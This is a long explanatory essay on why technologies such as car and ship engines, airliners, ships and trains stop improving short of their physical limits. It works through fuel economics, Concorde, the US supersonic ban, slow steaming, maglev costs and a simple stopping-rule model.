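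Engines of similar size can also differ a good deal in efficiency. Korlak simulated two ship engines with nearly the same stroke and speed, and one was up to 2.9 percentage points less efficient, mainly because it compressed the gas less. Peak efficiency in ordinary car-sized engines has risen from 35 percent in the Camry's engine to 48 percent in Geely's. Weichai's lorry engine matches the best ship engines, though it is far smaller.

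Ship engines are probably more efficient partly because they are larger, and much of the difference between cars and ships in actual use comes from ships' steadier loads. But size and load don't explain why most petrol cars stayed so far below the efficiency that engines of their size could reach. A better explanation is that a more efficient engine would save a car's owner little money on fuel. Fuel costs also influence engine size, since a ship owner has a strong reason to install a huge, slow engine if it saves fuel.

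### Tractors, fuel prices and emission rules

The average fuel efficiency of farm tractors rose from 1920 to 1940 and then stayed flat until the data end in 1970, according to a series from Devendra Sahal's *Patterns of Technological Innovation* (1981) described by AI Impacts. A physical limit is an unlikely cause, because diesel engines later improved. AI Impacts suggests that falling fuel prices could have reduced the incentive to improve, but does not test this. The Second World War diverted research in several fields, but it cannot by itself explain a 30-year plateau. Tractor makers may also have run out of ways to improve one basic design.

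The payback time depends on the price of fuel. If petrol fell from $1.20 to $0.60 a litre, the car owner in the example would need 15 years to recover the extra $1,000. At $2.40 a litre, it would take less than four years.

Government fuel-economy standards also give manufacturers a reason to build efficient engines, even when the fuel savings alone would not persuade buyers. India plans stricter standards for 2027 and 2032, according to *Technologies and Strategies for High Brake Thermal Efficiency Gasoline Engine* (2026). Automacha's *Dongfeng Hybrid Petrol Engine With 48.09% Thermal Efficiency* links the new Chinese hybrids to tighter fuel-consumption standards.

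Limits on nitrogen oxides can instead lower efficiency, because they discourage the hot combustion that efficient engines rely on, as they do in gas turbines. In Korlak's comparison, the less efficient ship engine, made by WinGD, meets the strictest international limits by burning a cooler mixture at a compression ratio of 6.25. Its rival from MAN has a ratio of 12 and needs extra equipment to meet the same limits. Korlak's results show that the low compression increases fuel use, although WinGD's *Low pressure DF technologies* (2026) advertises compliance "without additional fuel consumption". MAN's most efficient version cleans the exhaust with a catalyst after it leaves the cylinders, so the combustion can stay hot.

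### Electric motors and the return of the Carnot limit

The Carnot limit does not apply to electric motors, because they do not turn heat into work. Current in the windings creates magnetic forces that turn the shaft, and in principle all the electrical energy could become work. Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* puts typical motors at around 90 percent efficiency, a factor of 1.1, or 0.5 dB, below the 100 percent limit. Most of the lost energy becomes heat in the windings and the iron core.

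An electric car as a whole loses more energy than its motor alone. According to *Where the Energy Goes*, charging loses about 10 percent of the electricity and the electric drive loses 15 to 20 percent. Between 65 and 69 percent reaches the wheels, or 87 to 91 percent if one counts braking energy again when the car reuses it. Ritchie calculates in *Most of the energy you put into a gasoline car is wasted* that as little as 224 terawatt-hours of electricity could replace 1,000 terawatt-hours of petrol, which is about 4.5 times as much energy.

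If a power station burns fuel to make that electricity, the Carnot limit applies to the power station instead. The table uses the power-station efficiencies from the previous section, an assumed 5 percent grid loss, and an efficiency of 89 percent for the car.

| Source of energy | Share of fuel energy delivered to the wheels |
|---|---|
| Record gas power station | 54% |
| Average American gas generation, 2019 | 40% |
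| Average American coal station, 2019 | 27% |
| Petrol hybrid | 24–38% |
| Petrol car | 16–25% |

An electric car running on average coal power uses fuel only slightly more efficiently than a good petrol car, and no more efficiently than many hybrids. An electric car running on gas power has a clear advantage, because a power station that serves thousands of drivers runs for enough hours to pay for equipment that no car could carry.

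## Why airliners, ships and trains do not travel faster

A large airliner flies for 3,000 hours a year or more, so an airline, like a shipowner, soon recovers the cost of an engine that saves fuel. Airlines have bought much better engines since 1960 and used them to burn less fuel at about the same speed.

Before then, airliner speeds were rising quickly. Most of the speeds below come from Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014), a talk that uses airliners as a parable for computing. The Boeing 707's speed is the 525 knots given earlier, which is a fast cruise for that aircraft.

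| Decade | Airliner | Cruising speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1920s | Junkers G 24 | 170 |
| 1930s | Douglas DC-3 | 333 |
| 1940s | Boeing Stratocruiser | 480 |
| 1950s | Boeing 707 | 972 |
| 1970s | Concorde | 2,150 |
| 2010s | Boeing 787 | about 900 |

From the Junkers to the 707, airliner speed grew by about 5 percent a year. Had that growth continued, airliners would now fly at about 35,000 kilometres an hour, faster than a satellite in low orbit. They actually fly at 885 to 965 kilometres (550 to 600 miles) an hour, according to *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator.

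### How drag rises near the speed of sound

At a fixed height, drag grows roughly with the square of speed, but an airliner can avoid most of this increase by flying higher. At 11 kilometres the air is about 30 percent as dense as at sea level, so an aircraft can fly 1.8 times as fast there with the same lift and drag.

Thin air no longer helps an airliner fly faster near the speed of sound, or Mach 1. Air speeds up as it passes over the curved top of a wing, so when the aircraft flies at Mach 0.8, some of that air is moving faster than sound. It slows down in a shock wave, a very thin layer in which the pressure jumps. The shock turns some of the air's motion into heat, and the jump in pressure can make the flow break away from the wing. Both add drag, which rises steeply over a few hundredths of a Mach number.

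Designers delay this by sweeping the wings back, because the shock depends mainly on the part of the airflow that crosses the wing at right angles. With 35 degrees of sweep, as on the 707, the speed of that part is Mach 0.70 when the aircraft flies at Mach 0.85. Later wings have flatter tops that weaken the shock. Manufacturers used most of that gain to make wings thicker and lighter, and only a little to fly faster.

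Above Mach 1 the whole aircraft makes shock waves, which carry energy away. A thin, slender aircraft makes weaker ones, but short, thin wings produce lift less efficiently. A rule of thumb from the aerodynamicist Dietrich Küchemann puts the best ratio of lift to drag for a supersonic aircraft at 4(M + 3)/M, where M is the Mach number. This gives 10 at Mach 2, while large subsonic jets reach 17 to 20.

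### The Breguet equation and Concorde's fuel

In level flight, lift equals weight, so the drag is the weight divided by the lift-to-drag ratio, L/D. The engines turn a share e of the fuel's energy into work against this drag. Each bit of fuel therefore carries the aircraft a certain distance, which grows as the aircraft gets lighter. Adding up these distances gives the Breguet range equation, named after the French aircraft builder Louis Breguet:

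range = (h/g) × e × (L/D) × ln(m₁/m₂)

Here h is the energy in a kilogram of fuel (about 43 million joules), g is the acceleration due to gravity, and m₁ and m₂ are the aircraft's masses at the start and end of the cruise. The first factor, h/g, is about 4,380 kilometres.

Speed does not appear in the equation, so flying faster uses more fuel only if it lowers L/D or e. Concorde's problem was its low lift-to-drag ratio. Its engines were more efficient than those of the early Boeing 747. At Mach 2, their intakes slowed the incoming air and compressed it about sevenfold before it reached the compressors. The table uses approximate values for the middle of an Atlantic crossing.

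| | Concorde | Boeing 747-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Cruising speed | 2,150 km/h | 900 km/h |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 7.1 | 17 |
| Engine efficiency, e | 40% | 32% |
| (h/g) × e × L/D | 12,400 km | 23,800 km |
| Fuel for 6,000 km, as a share of starting mass | 38% | 22% |
| Mass in mid-flight | 140 t | 250 t |
| Fuel per km | 11.3 kg | 10.5 kg |
| Seats | 100 | 400 |
| Fuel per 100 seat-kilometres | 14 litres | 3.3 litres |

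Concorde burned slightly more fuel per kilometre than an aircraft with four times as many seats, or just over four times as much per seat. Differences in drag and engines account for a factor of 1.9. The remaining factor of 2.2 comes from Concorde's greater mass per seat, part of which was the fuel it had to carry for the rest of the journey. Its real consumption was higher, because the table excludes the climb and the acceleration through Mach 1, for which the engines burned extra fuel in their exhaust.

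### What an hour saved costs a passenger

Concorde cut the flight time between New York and London from about seven hours to three and a half (National Geographic, *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back*, 2026). Over that distance, about 5,550 kilometres, a Concorde seat needed about 780 litres of fuel and a 747 seat about 180. At an assumed $0.80 a litre, the extra 600 litres cost $480, or nearly $140 for each hour saved.

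Passengers paid much more than that, because the fares from 100 seats also had to cover the crew and the upkeep of a tiny fleet. In 1997 a return ticket cost $7,995, about 30 times the cheapest fare on the route. The round trip saved seven hours, so someone who would otherwise have bought the cheapest ticket paid about $1,100 extra for each hour saved. US government guidance from the 2010s values an hour of air travel at about $35 for leisure passengers and $60 for business passengers.

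First-class passengers, however, could fly on Concorde for not much more than they paid on ordinary jets. The difference in fuel per passenger was also much smaller, because a first-class seat takes up the space of several ordinary ones. But there are few such passengers, and from the mid-1990s airlines began to offer them flat beds, which made a slower overnight flight easier to accept.

Airlines have also turned down smaller increases in speed. In 2001 Boeing offered them the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown at up to Mach 0.98 and saved about 50 minutes between London and New York. They preferred lower fuel bills, and at the end of 2002 Boeing dropped it in favour of what became the 787, which flies at Mach 0.85 and which Boeing promised would use about 20 percent less fuel. At 3 litres per seat per 100 kilometres, a fifth of the fuel for that crossing is 33 litres, worth $27, so each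 hour saved would have cost about $33 per seat in fuel.

That price is close to the official value of a leisure passenger's time, so the decision was not obvious. But airlines were short of money after the September 2001 attacks, and most passengers choose flights by fare. Saving 50 minutes also matters less to someone whose door-to-door journey takes 12 hours.

### Why the first supersonic airliners failed

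In the 1960s, much of the industry expected supersonic aircraft to take over long routes. Boeing won a US government competition with its design for the 2707, which would have flown at nearly three times the speed of sound. According to Idle Words, Boeing's top engineers got themselves assigned to it, while the company treated the 747 as a stopgap that would later carry freight.

Development cost was the first obstacle. The swinging wings of Boeing's 2707 proved too heavy, and the company had to start again with fixed ones. The US government was paying most of the cost, and Congress ended the funding in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype. Opponents also objected to the noise and to possible damage to the ozone layer. Britain and France carried on with Concorde, which cost at least £1.5 billion to develop in 1976 money. That is more than £100 million for each of the 14 aircraft that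 entered airline service, when each sold for about £23 million. The same sum spread over 200 aircraft would come to less than £8 million each.

Fuel was cheap when the Concorde and 747 projects began. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, two years before Concorde carried its first paying passengers. Each rise in fuel prices added over four times as much to the cost of a Concorde seat as to the cost of a 747 seat.

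The sonic boom was a separate problem. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), shock waves from different parts of an aircraft merge as they travel down, forming the two that make up the boom, one from the nose and one from the tail. In 1964 the government tested public reaction by flying supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City for six months, making 1,253 booms. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973. It said it wanted to keep booms from reaching the ground, not to limit speed itself, but researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom.

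Airlines once held options on about 70 Concordes, but Pan Am and TWA gave theirs up in January 1973, and almost all the others followed. Only British Airways and Air France, the national airlines of the two countries that had paid for the aircraft, flew it regularly on their own account. Each had seven. Concorde could cross the Atlantic without a stop, but not the Pacific. After a crash near Paris killed 113 people in July 2000, both airlines grounded their Concordes for more than a year. Demand was weak when flights resumed, and both airlines retired the aircraft in 2003.

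### The American rule change

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. *Boom Year in Review 2025* (2025), from Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner, says the order "effectively lifted" the ban. But when the FAA proposed a replacement a year later, it still described the ban as current law.

The FAA's proposal would limit the pressure of the sonic boom instead of the speed of the aircraft. A boom could raise the air pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, while Concorde's raised it by about 1.9, or 17 times as much. Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026) says public comments were due by 17 August 2026. The FAA aims to complete this rule and a second one on takeoff and landing noise by mid-2027. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) reports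 that Congress is also considering a Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act.

An aircraft could meet the limit using a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels at about 295 metres a second in the cold air at cruising height and about 340 in the warmer air near the ground, so shock waves bend upwards as they descend. In still air, they turn back before reaching the ground if the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level, about 1,225 kilometres an hour. That is Mach 1.15 at cruising height, though wind and temperature change the figure.

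Mach cutoff would therefore allow flights about a third faster than today's. New York to Los Angeles, about 4,000 kilometres, would take 3.3 hours of cruising instead of 4.4. Aircraft could not use the technique at Mach 1.7 or 2, and Mach 1.15 is close to the speed at which drag is highest relative to the pressure of the oncoming air. The FAA also says its rule would not permit aircraft with a softened boom if the boom's pressure still exceeds the limit. It does not expect an international standard for such aircraft until 2031.

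### Where the test aircraft stand

NASA is studying quieter sonic booms with the X-59, a research aircraft shaped to keep its shock waves from merging. It first flew on 28 October 2025 (D'Urso, *NASA’s X-59 QueSST Heads to Kennedy Space Center*, 2026) and passed Mach 1 on 5 June 2026 (NASA, *Supersonic!*, 2026). A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet (16.8 kilometres), the conditions for its main experiments (Aviation Week, *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’*, 2026). In October, NASA (2026) published a picture of the cockpit display showing Mach 1.53.

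By the end of that month the X-59 had made more than 40 flights, according to AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026). NASA announced on 23 November that it had formally taken over the aircraft from its builder, Lockheed Martin. The aircraft's noise is harder to establish than its speed. On the Mach 1.4 flight, an F-15 flying alongside made its own sonic boom, which drowned out the sound NASA wanted to study, according to GeekRadar's *NASA now owns the X-59* (2026).

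Boom Supersonic's small test aircraft, the XB-1, passed Mach 1 in January 2025 and demonstrated Mach cutoff the following month. The company's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers up to 7,871 kilometres at Mach 1.7. Boom Supersonic's *Boom Fact Sheet* (2025) lists 130 orders and pre-orders and nearly $1 billion of investment. Airbus and Boeing have usually spent more than $10 billion developing each entirely new large airliner.

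On 21 November 2026 Boom ran the core of Overture's engine for the first time. The company still has to test the core further, develop the complete engine and obtain certification (Ryan, 2026, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*). It will first use the core in a 42-megawatt gas turbine that generates electricity for AI data centres, with deliveries due from mid-2027. Boom had $1.2 billion of orders for these turbines, and its chief executive, Blake Scholl, told Aerospace America that their profits would pay for the airliner. PaxEx.Aero's *Boom Pivots to Power* casts doubt on the finances, partly because one large customer may lack the cash to pay.

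Boom aims to deliver its first Overture aircraft in 2029. Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Scott Kirby, chief executive of United Airlines, which has ordered the aircraft, said in October 2026 that "it's going to take longer". Kirby did not say which stage would be late, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026).

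### How much of the plateau was regulation

Fuel costs explain well why ordinary airliners stopped getting faster near Mach 0.85. The ban on supersonic flight cannot explain this, because it applies only above Mach 1. Airlines could have bought the Sonic Cruiser without a change in the law.

The evidence is mixed on how much the ban on supersonic flight over land held back supersonic airliners. Supersonic flight over the oceans stayed legal, but the London to New York route, which had as many rich passengers as any in the world, supported only a handful of aircraft. The British and French governments wrote off most of the development cost, so airlines did not have to repay it, yet only the two countries' national airlines bought Concorde. Repealing the ban would not have reduced Concorde's fuel use per seat.

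The ban may have influenced decisions made before it, because the FAA had proposed it in 1970. Congress cancelled the 2707 two years before the ban, and Pan Am and TWA gave up their options a few months before it. The ban also closed the large American domestic market. This reduced the number of aircraft over which development costs could be spread, and made an improved successor to Concorde less likely.

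Without a ban, manufacturers might have sold a few hundred supersonic aircraft to carry passengers with the most expensive tickets. Ordinary passengers would probably still fly at Mach 0.85, because they would not have paid for four times as much fuel.

### What improved instead of speed

The Breguet equation also shows how subsonic airliners came to use less fuel. The values below are approximate, for a long flight.

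| | Boeing 707 (1960s) | Boeing 747-200 (1970s) | Boeing 787-9 (2010s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine efficiency | 26% | 32% | 39% |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 18 | 17 | 20 |
| Mass per seat in mid-flight | 0.80 t | 0.63 t | 0.64 t |
| Fuel per 100 seat-kilometres | 4.9 litres | 3.3 litres | 2.3 litres |

Fuel use per seat fell by about half. Better engines account for a factor of 1.5, lower mass per seat for 1.25 and better aerodynamics for 1.1.

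A jet engine has to turn heat into moving air and then use that air to push the aircraft. The share of the air's added energy that does useful work is

2/(1 + w/v)

where v is the speed of the aircraft and w the speed of the exhaust. At 250 metres a second, an engine with an exhaust speed of 600 metres a second puts 59 percent of that energy to use. If the exhaust leaves at 350, the figure is 83 percent, but the engine has to move three and a half times as much air for the same thrust. Modern engines do this with a large fan at the front that pushes most of the air around the hot core. In the 747's first engines about five times as much air went around the core as through it, and in the 787's the ratio is nine or ten.

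Large fans suit subsonic aircraft, but at Mach 2 they would cause too much drag. A supersonic aircraft therefore needs narrower engines with a faster exhaust, which are also louder at takeoff. The adoption of large fans saved more fuel than any other change, so it put supersonic aircraft at a greater disadvantage.

Jet engines still have room to improve. Frei and Mäder (2006), in *Technology Speed of Civil Jet Engines*, concluded that the engines had not reached the limit set by the second law of thermodynamics. For gas at 1,900 K and outside air at 217 K, the Carnot limit is 89 percent, more than twice the 787's efficiency of 39 percent.

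The average US domestic airfare per mile also fell by more than half between 1978 and the late 2010s, after adjusting for inflation. Better aircraft were only part of the reason. The government stopped setting fares in that period, and airlines now charge separately for services that tickets once included.

Airline safety improved far more than fuel use or fares. Worldwide, passenger deaths fell from about one per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 to one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a 39-fold drop.

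### Slow steaming at sea

The water resistance on a ship grows roughly with the square of its speed. Power is resistance multiplied by speed, so it rises with about the cube. A ship that sails 10 percent slower needs 0.9³, or 73 percent, of the power. The voyage takes 11 percent longer, so the ship uses 0.9², or 81 percent, of the fuel. Resistance rises more steeply for very fast ships because they push up large waves.

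A shipowner can use this to find the cheapest speed. Let F be the value of a day of the ship's time, including its crew and what it could earn elsewhere. Let p be the price of fuel per tonne and kV³ the tonnes burned per day at speed V. The cost per kilometre is then proportional to

(F + pkV³)/V

which is lowest when the daily fuel bill, pkV³, is half of F. If fuel doubles in price, the best speed falls by 21 percent. It falls by the same amount if the value of the ship's time halves.

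For a container ship that burns 225 tonnes of fuel a day at 24 knots and whose time is worth $150,000 a day, the cheapest speed is 25 knots when fuel costs $300 a tonne. At $600 a tonne it is 20 knots, and if a slump in trade also halves the value of the ship's time, it is 16 knots.

Fuel prices peaked in the summer of 2008, and the financial crisis then left shipping companies with more ships than cargo. They responded by sailing more slowly, a practice the industry calls slow steaming. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations' shipping agency, estimated that between 2007 and 2012 the average ship slowed by 12 percent relative to its design speed and cut its daily fuel use by 27 percent. The cube rule predicts a 32 percent cut, but some of the fuel runs lights, pumps and refrigerated containers, which need the same power at any speed.

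Slow steaming continued when fuel became much cheaper after 2014, because there were still too many ships and owners had begun ordering new ones with smaller engines. Sailing 10 percent slower takes 11 percent more ships to move the same cargo, but the extra ships cost little to use when many would otherwise be idle.

Much faster ships had existed for decades. The liner United States crossed the Atlantic in 1952 at an average of more than 35 knots, but passengers willing to pay for speed soon switched to flying. In the early 1970s the American company Sea-Land bought eight container ships capable of 33 knots. Rising fuel prices made them too expensive to run, and Sea-Land sold them to the US Navy in the early 1980s.

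Airliners did not slow down nearly as much as ships when fuel became expensive. A ship keeps saving fuel as it slows. An airliner below about Mach 0.8 can fly at the altitude that gives its best lift-to-drag ratio, so slowing down further does not reduce its drag, and its engines become less efficient. Its best speed is therefore just below the speed at which drag rises steeply, whatever fuel costs.

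### Trains and magnetic levitation

Trains in regular service kept getting faster after airliners had stopped. Japan's first high-speed line opened in 1964 with a top speed of 210 kilometres an hour. French trains reached 300 in 1989, and Chinese trains reached 350 in 2008. In 2007, a French test train reached 574.8 kilometres an hour, the record for trains on wheels.

The record train was shorter than normal, with larger wheels, more power and a higher voltage in the overhead wire. A railway running trains at such speeds all day would quickly wear out its rails and wires. Forces in curves, braking distances and air resistance all grow with the square of speed. A faster line therefore has to be straighter and leave more space between trains. Overcoming air resistance takes most of the energy at high speed. The table shows the effect on a 400-kilometre journey at constant speed.

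| Speed (km/h) | Time (minutes) | Energy used against air resistance (300 km/h = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 80 | 1 |
| 350 | 69 | 1.4 |
| 500 | 48 | 2.8 |
| 575 | 42 | 3.7 |

Going from 200 to 300 kilometres an hour saves 40 minutes. Going from 500 to 575 saves 6, for a third more energy.

Speed records can stall even when the vehicles don't carry paying passengers. AI Impacts finds three plateaus in the land speed record, lasting 12, 24 and 27 years. The longest ended in 1997, when a British car with two jet engines drove faster than sound. A record attempt needs someone to pay for a single run, which few people are willing to do.

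Magnetic levitation, or maglev, removes one obstacle to faster trains, which is wheel wear. Magnets hold the train above its track and push it forward. A Japanese maglev train with people on board reached 603 kilometres an hour in 2015. Trains on a 30-kilometre line in Shanghai ran at up to 431 kilometres an hour in regular service for years, though the operator later reduced the top speed to 300. Maglev trains still have to push through the air, and they cannot use existing tracks.

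Japan is building a maglev line from Tokyo to Nagoya for trains that run at about 500 kilometres an hour. The trip will take 40 minutes, compared with nearly an hour and a half on the present line. Much of the 286-kilometre route runs through tunnels, and in 2025 the railway company estimated that the line would cost ¥11 trillion and open no earlier than the mid-2030s. At 2 percent, interest on that sum would be ¥220 billion a year. If 50 million passengers a year each saved 45 minutes, they would have to pay about ¥5,900, or roughly $40, for each hour saved just to cover the interest. At 4 percent, they would have to pay twice as much.

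## What decides how near a field comes to its limit

Improvement stops when one more step costs as much as it is worth to whoever pays for it. Airlines made this judgment about the Sonic Cruiser, car buyers make it about engines, and the same question applies to whether an hour saved on Japan's maglev line is worth its price. A small model of this stopping rule shows how one field can come almost to its physical limit while another stops at twice its limit.

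### A model of the stopping rule

Let the gap G be the ratio of the power or fuel a product uses to the minimum possible, so a product with G = 2 uses twice the minimum, and let e = G − 1 be the excess. If the minimum power or fuel for each use costs p, what a real product needs costs p(1 + e).

Suppose that halving the excess always doubles the cost of achieving it. Part of that cost is a one-off design cost, A/e, which N uses share. The rest is an extra cost on every use, b/e, for better materials or more upkeep. The total cost per use is

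p(1 + e) + (b + A/N)/e

which is lowest when

e = √((b + A/N)/p)

The numbers in the next table are invented. For the code, a use is one device over its lifetime, p is $10, A is $100,000 and b is zero, because copying the code costs nothing. For the aircraft engine, a use is one flight, p is $10,000, A is $1 billion and b is $10,000.

| Number of uses | Best gap for the code | Best gap for the aircraft engine |
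|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 (3 dB) | 4.3 (6.4 dB) |
| 1 million | 1.1 (0.4 dB) | 2.05 (3.1 dB) |
| 100 million | 1.01 (0.04 dB) | 2.0 (3.0 dB) |

The code's gap keeps shrinking as sales grow. At 100 million devices, its designers can spend $10 million, or only 10 cents a device. The engine's gap never falls below 2, however many flights share the design cost, because every flight incurs the extra $10,000. If the price of fuel doubled, that minimum would fall only to 1.7.

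The assumption about halving and doubling is the weakest part of the model. It describes the refinement of a single method reasonably well, but a new idea can cut the cost abruptly, as turbo codes did. Many designs also have a limit of their own, which makes them prohibitively expensive before they reach the physical limit.

In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) also divide the cost of an improvement into a cost per unit and a redesign cost spread over all units. They collected records of about 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For the typical property they examined in detail, such as the clock speed of memory chips, only 1.46 percent of products came within about a quarter of the best value on the market. One would expect this if most buyers have no use for the best. But the catalogues gave no prices or sales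 figures, and a component that is mediocre in one respect may be excellent in another.

### The rule in an airliner's cockpit

Airlines apply the stopping rule to speed on ordinary flights. *Fuel Conservation Strategies* (Roberson, 2007) describes how pilots of Boeing aircraft enter a cost index into the flight computer, which calculates the cheapest speed. The index is the hourly cost of flying in dollars, excluding fuel, divided by the price of fuel in cents per pound. At an index of 0, which treats time as free, a Boeing 757 cruises at Mach 0.778. Its speed rises to Mach 0.794 at an index of 70 and to Mach 0.847 at the highest setting, which treats fuel as free.

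The index also sets how much extra fuel an aircraft should burn to save one more minute. At an index of 12, an hour is worth as much as 1,200 pounds of fuel, so the aircraft should speed up until saving another minute would burn an extra 20 pounds (9 kilograms). At an index of 45, the figure is 75 pounds.

One airline that Roberson describes had been using a cost index of 45 for its 737-700s when the best value was 12. Switching to 12 would add three minutes to a typical 1,000-mile trip and save almost $2 million a year. Corrections across the airline's fleets would save $4 million to $5 million. An airline can therefore have the right formula in its cockpits and still stay some way from its economic optimum for a long time. The rule predicts only roughly where improvement will stop.

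### Repeated costs, buyers' wishes and substitutes

The contrast between codes and aircraft engines is the clearest support for the first factor, whether an improvement costs something once or on every use. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) estimates how fast performance improves in 1,757 fields. Most of the 20 fastest involve software, which costs almost nothing to copy. The estimated rates are 229 percent a year for network management software, 14 percent for combustion engines and 8.8 percent for electric motors. These estimates also support the first factor, but only indirectly, because a field can improve quickly and still end far from its limit.

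A field may also stay further from its limit because buyers want improvements used for something else. Between 1980 and 2006 the average mileage of new American vehicles rose by only about 15 percent, according to MIT News. Their weight rose by 26 percent and their horsepower by 107 percent. The economist Christopher Knittel calculated that mileage would have risen by 60 percent if size and power had stayed the same, so most of the progress went into bigger, more powerful cars.

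Buyers' choices can change again. EPA (2026), the US environmental regulator, reports a record average of 27.2 miles per gallon for model year 2024, 41 percent more than in 2004. Electric cars count towards the average and account for part of the rise.

A cheaper substitute can end progress toward a limit even when buyers badly want more of what the limit restricts. Mobile operators want more capacity, but another antenna or cell gives them far more than a better code could. Owners of optical cables can likewise use spare wavelengths or lay more fibre. Spacecraft designers had no cheap alternative to a better code, and, as one would expect, the codes that came closest to the limit were first used in deep space.

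### Cheaper components, regulation and theory

Codes did add a cost to every use, because each receiver needs a decoder. With the invented numbers above, a b of 10 cents would have kept the code's gap above 0.4 dB however many units were sold. If chips then became 100 times cheaper, that floor would fall to 0.04 dB without any progress in coding. The real fall in the cost of electronics was far larger. Alloys, coatings and blade cooling helped gas turbines in a similar but weaker way, but nothing comparable reduced the drag of a wing near the speed of sound.

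Regulation can move the stopping point either way. A fuel tax or a mileage standard makes saving fuel worth more, which raises p in the model. Limits on nitrogen oxides make hot combustion more expensive, which raises b. A ban, such as the American one on supersonic flight over land, stops a design regardless of what passengers would pay. In the cases here, regulation mostly reinforced a stop that had other economic causes. The new Chinese hybrid engines are the main exception.

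It is harder to say how much a field gains from a theory that shows how to reach the limit. Shannon's theorem set a target in 1948 but gave no usable code, and turbo codes came 45 years later. Density evolution then helped designers close most of the last half decibel within about a decade. Carnot's theory showed engineers in 1824 that they should supply heat at a higher temperature, but they spent the next two centuries looking for metals that could withstand it. Theory seems to shorten the search much more when engineers lack knowledge than when they lack a suitable material.

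Some researchers think technical difficulty matters more than money. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) concludes that a field's rate of improvement depends at least partly, and possibly largely, on how its components interact and how its designs scale, not on research investment. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) uses a model to show how a few bottleneck components can stall a whole technology until someone improves one, which produces long pauses and occasional large changes.

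The economic and bottleneck accounts overlap because a difficult step is also expensive. But higher fuel prices should restart progress if it stopped because buyers wouldn't pay for more, and not if it stopped at a technical bottleneck. Ships slowed down when fuel became expensive, as the economic account predicts. American steam stations fit the bottleneck account better. Their average efficiency stayed near 33 percent through the oil crises of the 1970s, when fuel prices rose several-fold, because hotter steam still corroded the metal.

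### The cases side by side

The table compares the best heat engines with the Carnot limit for the temperatures of their hottest gas and the outside air. It assumes the same 89 percent limit for ships as for petrol engines. Nobody knows the physical limit for fibre, so the table gives the distance from the practical ceiling that Lavery and colleagues expect.

| Field | Gap | Main factor | Outcome |
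|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 1.01 in simulation, up to 1.26 in equipment | One design serves every device, and decoders became cheap | Almost at the physical limit |
| Optical fibre (data rate) | About 2.2 | Extra wavelengths, cores and cables are cheaper than more bits per hertz | Growth through wider bands and more glass |
| Gas power stations | 1.3 | Long running hours repay costly equipment | Slow progress towards a design limit |
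| Car engines | 2.2–2.5 for ordinary petrol | Owners burn too little fuel to repay a dearer engine | Long stay at 35–40 percent, now rising in hybrids |
| Airliners | 2.3 for engines, no useful figure for speed | Higher speed costs fuel on every flight | Same speed since about 1960, half the fuel per seat |
| Ships | About 1.7 for engines, no useful figure for speed | Fuel is a large share of costs, and power rises with the cube of speed | Efficient engines, slower ships |

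Several episodes fit the stopping rule badly. The rule assumes that somebody knows about the next step and has worked out what it would cost, but coding theorists ignored LDPC codes until the mid-1990s, although chips had by then been cheap enough for years.

In the 1960s, American utilities went past their economic optimum by buying steam stations that ran too hot and were too large, and they pulled back when the repair bills arrived. Concorde went much further past its own optimum, because two governments paid for the development and did not need a return. The Sonic Cruiser would have cost about as much per hour saved as a leisure passenger's time is worth, so weighing cost against benefit could have justified either building it or dropping it.

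Petrol engines fit the rule least well. Their peak efficiency has risen from 35 to 48 percent since the 2000s, although the saving to a typical owner stayed small. Mileage standards and the electric motor in hybrids explain much of the rise, but someone who applied the rule to car buyers alone in 2005 would have predicted that efficiency would stay flat for longer.

### Plateaus in eleven long series

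Six cases are too few to show how common plateaus are. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, examined eleven long series of performance data. He counted 23 periods of progress averaging 20 years and 18 plateaus averaging 21 years. He identified both by eye and did no statistical analysis. A plus sign in the table marks a plateau that was still running when the data ended.

| Series | Data | Start of each plateau and its length in years |
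|---|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency of tractors (average) | 1920–1970 | 1940: 30+ |
| Pulling force of locomotives (average) | 1904–1967 | 1955: 10 |
| Efficiency of steam power stations (average) | 1920–1970 | 1933: 5; 1943: 5; 1960: 10+ |
| Altitude reached by people (record) | 1920–2023 | 1935: 16; 1970: 53+ |
| Land speed (record) | 1898–1997 | 1909: 12; 1939: 24; 1970: 27 |
| Height of structures (record) | 1950–2020 | 1963: 46 |
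| Superconducting temperature (record) | 1910–2020 | 1988: 27 |
| Particle accelerator energy (record) | 1930–2010 | 1935: 5; 1960: 20 (slowdowns only) |
| Light intensity (record) | 1936–2010 | 1943: 17; 1976: 19 |
| Data rate times distance in fibre (record) | 1975–2000 | 1985: 5 |
| Span of bridges (record) | 1900–2020 | 1937: 45 |

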